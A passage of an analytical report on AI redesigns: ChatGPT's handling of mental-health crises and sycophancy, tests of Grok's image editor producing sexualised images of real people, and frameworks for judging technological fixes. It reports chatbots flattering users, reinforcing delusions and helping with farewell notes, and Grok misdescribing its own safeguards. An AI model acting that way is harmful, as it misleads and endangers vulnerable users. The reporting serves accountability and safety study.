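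OpenAI's other tests also showed improvement, but by differing amounts. On a set of difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, automated scoring rated 92% of the new model's replies acceptable, up from 27% for the previous GPT-5, which is an 89% fall in bad replies. Clinicians who compared the new model's replies with GPT-4o's found only 39% fewer bad ones. The results may differ because the clinicians were stricter, the conversations were different, or the first GPT-5 handled these cases worse than GPT-4o. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable, so OpenAI's count of bad replies depends partly on professional opinion.

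### What outside testers found

In October 2025, the child advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. They found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the particular condition, but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behavior, published a much larger test on 31 August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and people experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The chatbots were 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026 by OpenAI and other companies. Transluce created 157 artificial users, many deliberately difficult, and had automated judges score each conversation for 14 behaviors defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Because the same artificial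 user could talk to every model, differences in the results were more likely to come from the models than from the users.

The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and two older models from Anthropic and Google. Newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often tried to connect the user with human support. The improvement therefore extends across the industry, although the worst of the newest models still failed in more than a third of these hard cases.

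Most of the remaining failures occurred when a model treated the user's situation as a task to complete. Recent models would write fiction about suicide even when details suggested that the user was the subject, and they sometimes helped with farewell notes. A reply might express concern but still supply the requested text, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). This is an improvement, because older models were more likely to supply the text without expressing concern, but adding a hotline number at the end does not undo the help already given.

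Engineers will find these cases harder to fix than flattery. A novelist and a person planning suicide may send the same request, and a chatbot that refused both would fail the novelist. The chatbot has to infer from the rest of the conversation which of them is probably writing, and it will sometimes be wrong. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that there will always be failures, and that developers need to anticipate them instead of trying to create a perfect model.

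Transluce tested the older models only through the API, and they may have behaved differently in the apps people used at the time. It also simulated the users, though it made them more realistic with anonymized patterns from real conversations that OpenAI and Anthropic supplied. It chose many of these users to be difficult, so its percentages are useful for comparing models but do not show how often the models fail with ordinary users.

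### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, with settings and safeguards for users aged 13 to 17. The company promised stronger protections, additional alerts to parents about eating disorders, and a chatbot that would not encourage emotional dependence. Common Sense Media's research arm had been testing teenagers' accounts that summer, so it repeated its prompts after the launch. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on 7 October, rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18.

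Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the institute's 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource. The table shows how often ChatGPT included each kind of help when replying to those 201 prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| Reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
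| Any medical or crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six replies, which chance could easily explain. The decline in hotline referrals is more convincing. On depression prompts they dropped from 63% to 3%, but referrals to hotlines for substance use rose from 4% to 58%. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, which would make it impossible to attribute the differences to the teen settings alone.

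The institute's reviewers thought much of the advice was clinically sound, and ChatGPT generally did not facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. This agrees with Transluce's finding that newer models rarely give dangerous help outright. But ChatGPT had almost stopped asking questions, which it had often used to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger. The share of replies to the 201 crisis prompts that contained a question fell from nearly all before the launch to 13% afterward. Ending on a question also keeps a conversation going, so OpenAI may have been trying to make ChatGPT less likely to prolong chats. If so, the change also removed a safety check. ChatGPT still often invited users to keep talking.

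In one simulated psychosis conversation, the tester received a feedback request to choose which of two replies they preferred. Feedback of this kind had helped OpenAI choose the sycophantic update in 2025. A person losing touch with reality is a poor judge of which reply is better and may well choose the one that confirms their delusion.

Testers also held explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, for up to an hour each. No parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). The institute found that some accounts had been linked for less than the required three hours and others for longer. It didn't say how many were in each group, so the delay may explain much of the result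 but can't explain all of it. OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help pages only after reviewing the draft report, so parents had no way to know about it.

The two sides also disagree about age prediction, software meant to move teenagers who register as adults into the teen version. Testers spent seven days posing as young teenagers on accounts registered to 19-year-olds, and none of the accounts switched, even after testers gave their age as 13. OpenAI said a prediction can take up to two weeks and relies on several signals by design. The test shows that a child can use an adult account, with its weaker protection, for at least a week, but it was too short to show that the software never works.

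OpenAI told Fried that its own larger dataset showed more hotline information appearing for users under 18 during the period. That increase could have happened without any improvement in ChatGPT's replies if more teenagers were using it, or if more of them were in crisis. A useful comparison would use the share of crisis conversations in which the information appeared.

Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, according to KSL's *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, and helped develop the 2025 parental controls, so hostility to the company is unlikely to explain its verdict. Robbie Torney, speaking for the group, had called those controls "a good starting point". He later told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that the teen version did not act very differently from its predecessor. He worried more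 that parents wouldn't be able to tell.

### Whether flattery pays

Experiments confirm that people like being agreed with, even when it does them no good. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed users' actions, and found that they did so about 50% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

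In one of two experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. Those who got the sycophantic one were afterwards 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. The conflicts were fairly minor. The researchers measured intentions right after a single conversation, so the study doesn't show how many people would actually have come back. OpenAI's own test of HH gives some evidence on that point, because its users did return more often.

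This preference can influence a chatbot even if its maker never trains it on user ratings. If engineers build several versions and release the one people return to most, they select for whatever brings people back, including flattery. Removing the thumbs-up signal would not change that. Return visits had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025, and a spokesperson told the Times that the company watches them because they show that ChatGPT is useful. People do return to useful products, but a return visit, like a click in a social media feed, does not show why someone came back.

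Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 ChatGPT users for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Loneliness may lead people to use a chatbot more, so this does not establish that heavy use harms them. But a company trying to increase use could be encouraging the people who are already doing worst to use it even more.

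OpenAI has nevertheless accepted some loss of use to make ChatGPT safer. It withdrew HH despite its good test results, made a less flattering model the default, and gave parents a way to turn ChatGPT off at night. Flattery can also drive people away, as the complaints about HH showed. But the users who complained publicly may have been quite different from those who came back every day.

In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The same month, Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and the company let users choose a friendlier personality. OpenAI did not go back to the old model, and Transluce's results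 suggest that most of the safety gains lasted. Commercial pressure seems to have limited how far OpenAI would go in making ChatGPT less like a friend, which is where Common Sense Media found the least change a year later.

### Why better replies do not yet show fewer injuries

By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits. Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT gave their son harmful information about suicide in the last months of his life, according to The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT's new parental controls* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended. These suits, like the design-defect claims against other chatbot makers, are allegations about individual people.

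The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Reporters went looking for these cases, so the count is a minimum and cannot be turned into a rate. It is also unclear how many of the crises ChatGPT caused. If a later search found fewer cases, the repairs might have worked, or reporters might have searched less.

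National statistics would not settle the question either. If the suicide rate among 800 million users were about the world average of 9 per 100,000 a year, roughly 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. A repair that prevented 200 deaths would be well worth making, but the drop would be too small to distinguish from ordinary yearly variation. ChatGPT may also prevent some deaths by persuading people to call for help, and those cases rarely reach a newspaper or a court.

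Transluce's results make it reasonable to expect that better replies would reduce injuries, if bad replies were causing them. Testing this would require following real people. OpenAI could introduce a new safeguard to randomly chosen groups of users at different times, then have independent researchers compare emergency admissions and deaths between the groups. OpenAI would know which users had the safeguard, but hospitals and coroners hold the records of who was hurt, and combining the two sets of records would mean handling highly private information.

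## Grok and sexualised images: restrictions and determined misuse

OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT mostly protect the people using it. In December 2025 and January 2026, however, people used the image editor in Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, against others. They had it edit photographs of real women and children to remove their clothes or put them in bikinis. Many of the resulting images appeared publicly on X, Musk's social network.

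### How the images spread

xAI had added an image generator to Grok the previous summer, with a "spicy mode" for adult content. People can use Grok on its own website, through an image and video tool called Grok Imagine, or inside X. Grok also has an account on X that anyone can address in a public post. When a user asked that account to alter a photograph, it posted the new picture where everyone could see it, including the person in it.

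Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, recorded the images Grok's account posted over 24 hours in early January. About 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or showed someone undressed, making up 85% of everything it generated, according to Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*. The five other leading websites for sexualized deepfakes averaged 79 new images an hour. Her count covers a single day near the height of the trend, so multiplying it by the number of days would probably overstate the total.

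AI Forensics, a nonprofit in Paris, analyzed more than 20,000 of Grok's images and found people in "minimal attire" in over half of them. Most were women, and 2% appeared to be minors (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). That share is well below Oh's 85%, but the two studies used different categories and samples. Both leave little doubt that sexualized pictures were a main use of the tool.

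The most widely quoted figure for children comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which extrapolated from a sample of images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites it as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Any such estimate depends on judging ages by appearance, and a sexualized picture of a child does not meet the legal definition of abuse material in every country. Generating even a tenth as many images would still be a serious failure.

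Musk at first treated the trend as a joke. He asked Grok to put his head on a picture of the actor Ben Affleck in a bikini and called the result "perfect", according to the technology blog Techdirt. After reports that users were making similar images of children, he said that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. He blamed the users, but it is hard to call the bikini edits misuse because he had applauded them as Grok's owner.

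### The January restrictions

Musk's companies announced three restrictions in less than a week.

| Date | Restriction | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Only paying subscribers can create or edit images | Announced by the Grok account on X, without naming other products |
| 14 January | No editing of real people into revealing clothing, such as bikinis | The Grok account on X, for all users |
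| 14 January | No images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing | The Grok account and Grok inside X, only in places where such images are illegal |

The subscription rule shut out the vast majority of users, so it probably reduced the number of images. It was also supposed to make offenders easier to identify, since subscribers have payment details on file. Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, told Nolan that people can easily give false information or use temporary payment methods, and that identifying someone afterwards does not limit the model. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, said many of the accounts that had targeted her were already verified. The British government said the rule was insulting to victims because it turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service.

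Identifying users has had some effect. According to Techdirt, by July police had arrested a number of people for making child abuse material with Grok, in some cases after X reported them. Those arrests may deter others, but they came after the images had been made.

On 14 January, X announced restrictions on the images themselves, two days after Britain's media regulator opened an investigation and the same day California announced one. In its statement, as Kapoor quotes it, X mentions the Grok account and Grok inside X, but not Grok's website or Grok Imagine.

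### What testers found afterward

Five days later, AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations between users and Grok. Desmarais reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that an "overwhelming" majority of the content depicted nudity or sexual activity. The researchers also found that the website and Grok Imagine still allowed what X had restricted. The share of sexual content is weak evidence on its own, because Grok permitted adult material and some of the images may have shown invented people. The difference between the products matters more, because it means that X had restricted only some of the ways to reach the image generator.

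On 20 January, Grok refused a request from Desmarais's outlet, Euronews Next, and said that nobody could reliably use it to make half-naked images of real people. A larger test soon showed that a chatbot's description of its own safeguards is poor evidence of how well they work.

Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed. They asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions and falsely said that the people shown had not agreed. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok produced sexualized images in response to 45 of 55 requests (82%) between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the pictures would be used to degrade the person.

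In a second round, on 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests, or 67%. That may reflect some improvement, but a difference this large from the first round would occur by chance about one time in ten, and xAI would not say whether it had changed anything. Some of the failures were not refusals, because Grok returned an error or a picture of somebody else. It described the request as inappropriate in only seven of the 98 attempts.

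The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so their test doesn't show whether Grok would have produced those.

They also found that Grok's public account was no longer producing sexualised images in such large numbers. This was an improvement for victims. A picture posted under a woman's own photograph reaches her friends, colleagues and followers at once, and she may have to watch strangers ask for more. Someone who makes the picture privately can still post it, but that takes another step and gives X another chance to stop it. Repeating Oh's 24-hour count would have measured the fall in public images but missed the images people made privately.

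### Why a filter cannot see consent

Image editors have many lawful uses that involve revealing clothes. A woman may want to see herself in a swimsuit before she buys it, and a swimwear company may edit pictures of models it has paid. Musk's picture of his own head on a bikini-clad body came from the same function as the abusive images. For adults, the difference is whether the person shown agreed, which can't be determined from the photograph or the request.

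A filter bases its decision on the photograph, the words of the request and perhaps the account's history. If these inputs have the same distribution for abusive users as for people who have permission, any filter that relies only on them will let through the same share of requests from each group. If it passes 90% of the lawful requests, it also passes 90% of the abusive ones. A more accurate model would not help, because the inputs contain no information about which users have permission.

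A company can check for consent, though each method has weaknesses. It could ask users to confirm that they have consent, but users can lie. It could compare the photograph with a live picture of the user's face, which would let people edit photographs of themselves and stop most edits of strangers. The company would then have to collect face data, and users could not edit a friend's photograph even with permission.

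The other choice is to refuse to put any real person in revealing clothing, whether or not that person consents, as X said its Grok account would. This blocks some lawful requests but also stops many abusive ones. The filter still has to determine whether a person is real and whether clothing is revealing, but a picture contains at least some evidence about both. The rule for children is simpler because no permission could make a sexualized image of a child acceptable. However, the filter then has to estimate age, and it will sometimes mistake a 16-year-old for an adult.

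Lawmakers face the same trade-off. Minnesota passed a law against "nudification" technology, and in July 2026 xAI sued to block it as unconstitutional. Mike Masnick, who runs Techdirt and thinks Grok deserves "social shunning", argued that the company was right because the law is far too broad.

Abusers also try again after a refusal. If a filter blocks 95% of abusive requests and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one image. With a filter that blocks 99%, the chance is 18%. At the 67% success rate of the second Reuters round, two attempts would produce at least one image about nine times in ten. Real attempts aren't independent, because a user can learn from each refusal and a good filter may reject the same photograph every time. A company can also suspend accounts after several refusals, as Tesla suspends Autopilot for inattentive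 drivers, but a determined abuser may open another account or switch to another product.

### What xAI left undone

The Reuters test was not hard for a filter, because the reporters stated in their requests that the person had not consented. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined every time when the reporters sent them identical or nearly identical requests.

The competitors' refusals are the best evidence that Grok had a design fault. Those companies had similar technology but designed their products to refuse, and the products remained popular and useful. The refusals are weaker evidence that the competitors could stop a determined abuser, who would not mention the lack of consent and would keep trying after one refusal.

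Vergnolle, who has studied X's duties under European law, describes how little effort went into prevention. According to internal documents, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year, by one outside estimate. The EU's Digital Services Act required X to assess the risks of its service every year, but none of its three reports assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

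X and xAI have said little in reply. xAI answered Reuters, Fortune and Euronews with the same automated message accusing them of lying. But X's announcement of 14 January shows that the company could restrict the editor within days once governments threatened it, and the drop in public images suggests that the restriction worked where X applied it.

Most of what went wrong in January therefore happened because xAI released an image editor that complied with openly abusive requests, connected it to a public account, and then restricted some ways of reaching it before others. The limits of filters had little to do with it. If xAI had refused all such edits everywhere, some people would still have disguised their requests, but there would have been far fewer sexualised images.

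### Nudify sites and downloadable models

People whose requests Grok refuses can turn to "nudify" sites, which remove the clothes from people in photographs. Many of these sites also turn photographs into explicit videos. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that the most popular sites received more than 38 million visits in October 2026, including 6.3 million from the European Union. That is about 51,000 visits an hour worldwide. Oh's comparison figure for deepfake websites, 79 images an hour, therefore probably missed a great deal of private use elsewhere. However, the number of visits doesn't show how many images were made, since some visitors leave without making any.

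These sites mainly rely on asking users to confirm consent through checkboxes and pop-up warnings. Mantzarlis tested ten of them with a realistic AI-generated photograph to avoid using a real person's picture. None rejected it because of its content, eight began to undress the figure without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites might conceivably have detected that the person wasn't real. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either get full access to how the sites process pictures or set up legal tests with real photographs that people have donated.

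At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labeled as Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba has published for anyone to download. Alibaba therefore cannot add a filter to the copies other people run. A site's operator could add one but has little reason to, because the site makes its money by undressing people in photographs.

The October figures do not show that Grok's restrictions drove people to nudify sites. They cover one month, nine months after the restrictions, and many of those visitors may never have used Grok. Measuring displacement would require data on visits to the same sites before, during and after January. Earlier, people may also have moved the other way, from nudify sites to Grok, when Grok offered something similar in public.

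Even if every determined abuser moved to nudify sites, the restrictions would have stopped others. Some people who joined a trend on X by typing a few words under a photograph would not have searched for one of these sites and uploaded the picture there. Nudify sites also lack the built-in audience that Grok has on X.

### What regulators have done

Governments reacted quickly to the images, but the main investigations of X remain unresolved. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed the next day. A national block stops both lawful and abusive uses, but it doesn't depend on the company's filter.

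Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened its investigation on 12 January. On 3 February it determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom had authority over X because users share content on it, but it warned that current law limits action against standalone chatbots, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. The law therefore covered Grok on X better than Grok elsewhere, as X's own restrictions did.

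In February and March, Ofcom researchers planned to test X and Grok on X using accounts Ofcom controlled. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, gives no results from those tests. The update narrows the case to X's duties on illegal content, after X corrected a separate fault that had let unverified accounts see some pornography. Ofcom has not issued a provisional decision. It could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, or ask a court to order internet providers to block the site.

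In the United States, the Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images, including deepfakes and copies, within 48 hours of a request, according to a Federal Trade Commission notice reprinted by Hays Post (2026). Platforms had to have a removal process by May 2026, and that month the commission sent warning letters to a dozen websites, Newsroom America reported. The 48 hours start only after a victim has found the image and asked for its removal. At the rate Oh measured, Grok's account would have posted more than 320,000 further images in that time. Many bikini pictures may also fall outside the law, which was written for more explicit images.

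*Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that several plaintiffs are also suing, alleging that Grok created naked images from photographs taken when they were children. xAI has sued one of its users over such material. These cases may settle how far a company can treat its product's output as the user's act.

The European Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act on 26 January and had not decided it by early December, when Vergnolle called it a test of whether the EU can enforce the rules it already has. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* lists fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide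 turnover. The ban also covers general image generators sold in the EU without adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection, according to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. The Commission has not yet settled which safeguards are adequate, and its draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

Nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites were still online in Germany and Italy on the day the EU's ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have been taken down. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament and a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". One day is too short to judge enforcement, but companies had known the date in advance.

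The Commission has also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they do to keep nudify apps out of their app stores, search results and social networks. Mantzarlis found that the sites still depended on mainstream companies such as Google and Cloudflare, and that Meta had carried advertisements for the platform behind one of them. These companies can make sites that use a downloaded model harder to find and more expensive to run, but they cannot change the model itself.

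## When a redesign removes a harm and when it does not

X's restrictions on Grok reduced the abuse that appeared in public, but much of the other abuse remained. Most of the other redesigns had similarly mixed results. The last column of the table shows how each redesign did on the three tests of success: whether the system behaves better, whether the harm that prompted the change has fallen, and whether total harm has fallen.

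| Case | Main cause | Change | Who bore the cost | Who worked against it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health risk score | Cost as the target | A target combining health and cost | Programs meant to save money; patients who would lose places | Nobody openly | Behavior better on past records; harm and total unknown |
| Welfare screening model | Unrepresentative cases, doubtful labels, a low threshold | Reweighted training cases | Applicants who faced needless investigations | Nobody gamed it, but a citizens' council opposed the project | Behavior better in tests but not in the pilot; more investigations |
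| Driving software | Conflicting traffic rules and a remote worker's error (Waymo); inattention (Tesla) | Software updates | The companies; Tesla drivers, through extra warnings | Drivers who ignored the warnings | Waymo's behavior probably better, with violations continuing; Tesla's result unpublished |
| Police facial recognition | False matches, and officers who relied on them | Better software, a higher threshold, rules on evidence | Police, in lost leads | British forces, which got the threshold lowered again | Behavior better; no evidence that wrongful arrests fell |
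| Social media feeds | Weights that favored engagement | New weights or a new order | Platforms, in some versions; some users | Publishers seeking reach; executives protecting engagement | Behavior better and hostility slightly lower in some experiments |
| ChatGPT | Rewards for pleasing users | New models, alerts, settings for teenagers | OpenAI, in lost use; users attached to GPT-4o | Some of those users | Behavior mostly better; nobody has counted injuries |
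| Grok's image editor | Compliance with openly abusive requests | Limits on who could edit and what | xAI; users with lawful requests | Abusers | Fewer public images; private images and total unknown |

None of these redesigns has been shown to reduce total harm, mainly because nobody has collected the figures. The correction to the kidney formula came closest, because researchers found that black candidates received more transplants and also checked whether everyone else received correspondingly fewer.

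These cases became famous because something went wrong. A repair that works immediately rarely leads to a lawsuit or investigation, so the table is a poor guide to how often redesign succeeds. It is more useful for finding what the failures have in common.

### Technological fixes

The argument for redesign is older than machine learning. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965, according to *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018). In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), he asked whether engineers could solve a social problem, or at least make it easier to solve, without first changing people's attitudes. He thought social problems were hard to solve because many people had to give up something they wanted, while an engineering project needed far fewer decisions.

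One of his examples was the intrauterine device for birth control. A woman has to accept it only once, but she has to remember the pill every day. Another was a car that protects a drunk driver in a crash, which he expected to save lives sooner than a campaign for careful driving.

Weinberg's idea of counting the decisions a fix needs explains much of the table. Waymo's update needed a decision by one company. Tesla's optional setting needed each owner of an existing car to find it in a menu, and Detroit's rules on evidence need every detective to follow them in every case. But a single decision can also undo a fix like Waymo's, as happened with the British police's threshold.

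Weinberg conceded that technological fixes tend to be incomplete and unstable, and to replace one social problem with another. He still valued them because they gave laws and attitudes time to change. But he overestimated how easily engineers can judge what will work. He expected huge nuclear desalination plants on many dry coasts within 20 years, and they never became common.

Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University and Richard Nelson of Columbia University tried to identify which problems such fixes can solve, in an article in *Nature* in 2008. They compared vaccination, which has succeeded even in a badly functioning American health system, with the teaching of reading, where a century of research has produced no method that clearly works best. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarizes their three rules:

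- The technology must contain most of the causes and effects that connect the problem to its solution. A vaccine does almost all the work of preventing a disease, whichever clinic gives the injection.
- People must be able to judge the results by criteria that few of them dispute.
- Research helps most when it improves a standardized technical core that already works, as vaccine makers have done for two centuries.

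The kidney correction met all three conditions. The formula helped determine when patients qualified, anyone with access to the registry could count transplants, and laboratories already used eGFR. Amsterdam's model did not meet the first two, because it learned from doubtful staff judgments and people disagreed about how to measure its fairness.

Facial recognition shows why the first rule matters. Developers had core technology that already worked and an agreed test of accuracy, and their programs improved quickly. But a wrongful arrest also requires a detective who doesn't look for other evidence, and more accurate matching doesn't make detectives look for it.

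The higher threshold in British police software is harder to explain with these rules. It was a number in an existing program, it directly reduced false matches, and a laboratory could measure the effect, yet police chiefs abandoned it within about a month. Sarewitz said technologies that meet the rules are better able to overcome political and organizational obstacles. That may be true on average, but the rules leave out whether the people in charge of a fix want to keep it.

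*A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, by Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, argues that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for technical progress. For example, Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery without an established theory or a standard design to build on. The paper recommends using the rules to screen out unpromising approaches. Amsterdam could have done this before it spent €500,000 by asking whether its staff agreed on which applications deserved investigation.

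### The people around the model

Engineers usually test a model by comparing its outputs with its inputs, which leaves out the people who act on the outputs. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, call this omission the framing trap. Their example is the scores judges use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. A developer may guarantee that the scores treat two groups equally, but judges don't always follow them.

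Suppose a score flags 30% of each group for detention. Judges release half of those flagged in one group and a sixth of those flagged in the other. If they detain nobody else, 15% of the first group and 25% of the second go to jail, even though the score flags both groups at the same rate.

Selbst and his colleagues also describe a ripple effect, in which people change their behavior in response to a new system. Publishers on Facebook did this when they wrote angrier posts, as did Tesla drivers who stopped watching the road. A company can't find such effects by running a new version on old data, because the old data records what people did before the change.

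They advise treating at least one social element, such as an institution or a human decision, as part of the system from the start. Detroit eventually took human decisions into account by restricting what detectives could do with a match. Designers cannot model everyone, so they still have to choose which people to include, and they may choose wrongly. Waymo's first repair addressed how its cars weighed traffic rules, but the system also included the remote assistant who misidentified a school bus.

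Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) also argue, in *AI safety is not a model property*, that most defenses against misuse belong outside the model, for example in scanners that check incoming mail. A phishing email tricks people into opening a harmful link or attachment, but its text can look like any other urgent message from an office. A chatbot asked to write one never sees the link, so to refuse every phishing email it would have to refuse to write emails at all.

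They made this claim mainly about misuse and thought it applied less to accidents. ChatGPT's flattery, for instance, came from how OpenAI trained the model, so training was a sensible place to correct it. Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that neither approach should be ruled out in general and that changing the model is sometimes the best option.

The Grok case supports Cullen, since competing chatbots refused the requests that Grok fulfilled. But the two positions differ only slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed intimate images made without consent as an exception to their argument, then withdrew the example because a model lacks information about who has consented. They still thought it reasonable for developers to block all generation of nudes, because this prevents much less legitimate use than blocking email writing would.

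### When the owner gains from the harmful feature

A company pays for a redesign, but other people often get most of the benefit. Suppose a change would spare users $100 million of harm a year but cost the company $40 million in income because people would use its system less. If users can recover only a fifth of their losses from the company, the change saves it $20 million in damages, and a company that considers only money will refuse. If users could recover half, the change would save the company $50 million, and it would go ahead.

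No company in the seven cases has published such a calculation, but several decisions are consistent with one. Zuckerberg would not accept a correction that substantially reduced Facebook's preferred measure of engagement. OpenAI accepted a ChatGPT that flattered users less and then set a goal of raising daily use, so commercial pressure limited the repair without reversing it. Buyers can have a similar reason to resist a redesign. A health score that selects sicker patients with lower bills saves an insurer less money. The fate of the corrected score remains unclear, and nobody has shown that this incentive is the reason.

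Incentives other than money also matter. British police forces earn nothing from facial recognition, but they wanted the lower threshold because it gave them more leads.

Some harmful features bring their owner no benefit. Facebook apparently lost nothing by removing the angry emoji's weight, but it learned this only by trying. Waymo gains nothing when its cars illegally pass school buses, and every violation damages its reputation. It had good reason to repair the fault quickly, but violations still continued for months. An owner who wants a repair to succeed will probably keep working on it, but can still misdiagnose the fault.

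### When use grows faster than safety improves

The harm a system does in a year is roughly

harm = exposure × rate × severity

where rate is the share of occasions that lead to harm and severity is the average damage each time. If a redesign cuts the rate by 80%, fivefold growth in use brings the total back to where it started. After a 50% cut, use only has to double. Waymo's reported plan for a fivefold larger fleet therefore requires each car to commit 80% fewer school bus violations just to keep the total level.

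Growth can also reduce total harm, if the system causes harm at a lower rate than whatever people would otherwise have used. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, so a robotaxi trip that replaces a human-driven one probably prevents injuries on balance. The alternative to a nudify app or an unnecessary welfare investigation is often nothing at all, so growth in those cases adds harm.

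Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written answers above its search results, show the effect of scale on a much milder harm. Oumi, an AI startup, measured their accuracy for The New York Times, whose article the Miami Herald reprinted as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2, with Gemini 3. The share of wrong answers fell from 15% to 9%, a cut of 40%.

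Use would have had to grow by two-thirds between the tests to cancel that improvement. According to Digiday, AI Overviews gained half a billion monthly users in one quarter of 2025, reaching two billion. If use kept growing by a third every quarter, it would have risen by nearly half over the four months between the tests. That growth would have offset most of the improvement, and the number of wrong answers would have fallen by roughly an eighth.

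Many wrong answers still remain. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour. At a 9% error rate, AI Overviews would give about 51 million wrong answers an hour if they appeared on every search, or about 10 million if they appeared on one search in five.

Both estimates are probably too high for ordinary searches. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of questions that its makers chose because at least one AI model had failed on them. Oumi also graded the answers with its own AI model, which can make mistakes. Google called the study seriously flawed, saying that SimpleQA contained errors and did not reflect what people search for. But even a 1% error rate on a fifth of searches would mean more than a million wrong answers an hour.

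Most of these errors matter little, such as an AI Overview that gave the wrong opening year for the Bob Marley Museum. But a wrong answer about a drug dose could injure someone, so a count of errors is a poor measure of harm unless it accounts for severity. The study also did not establish whether people would have found better answers in ordinary search results.

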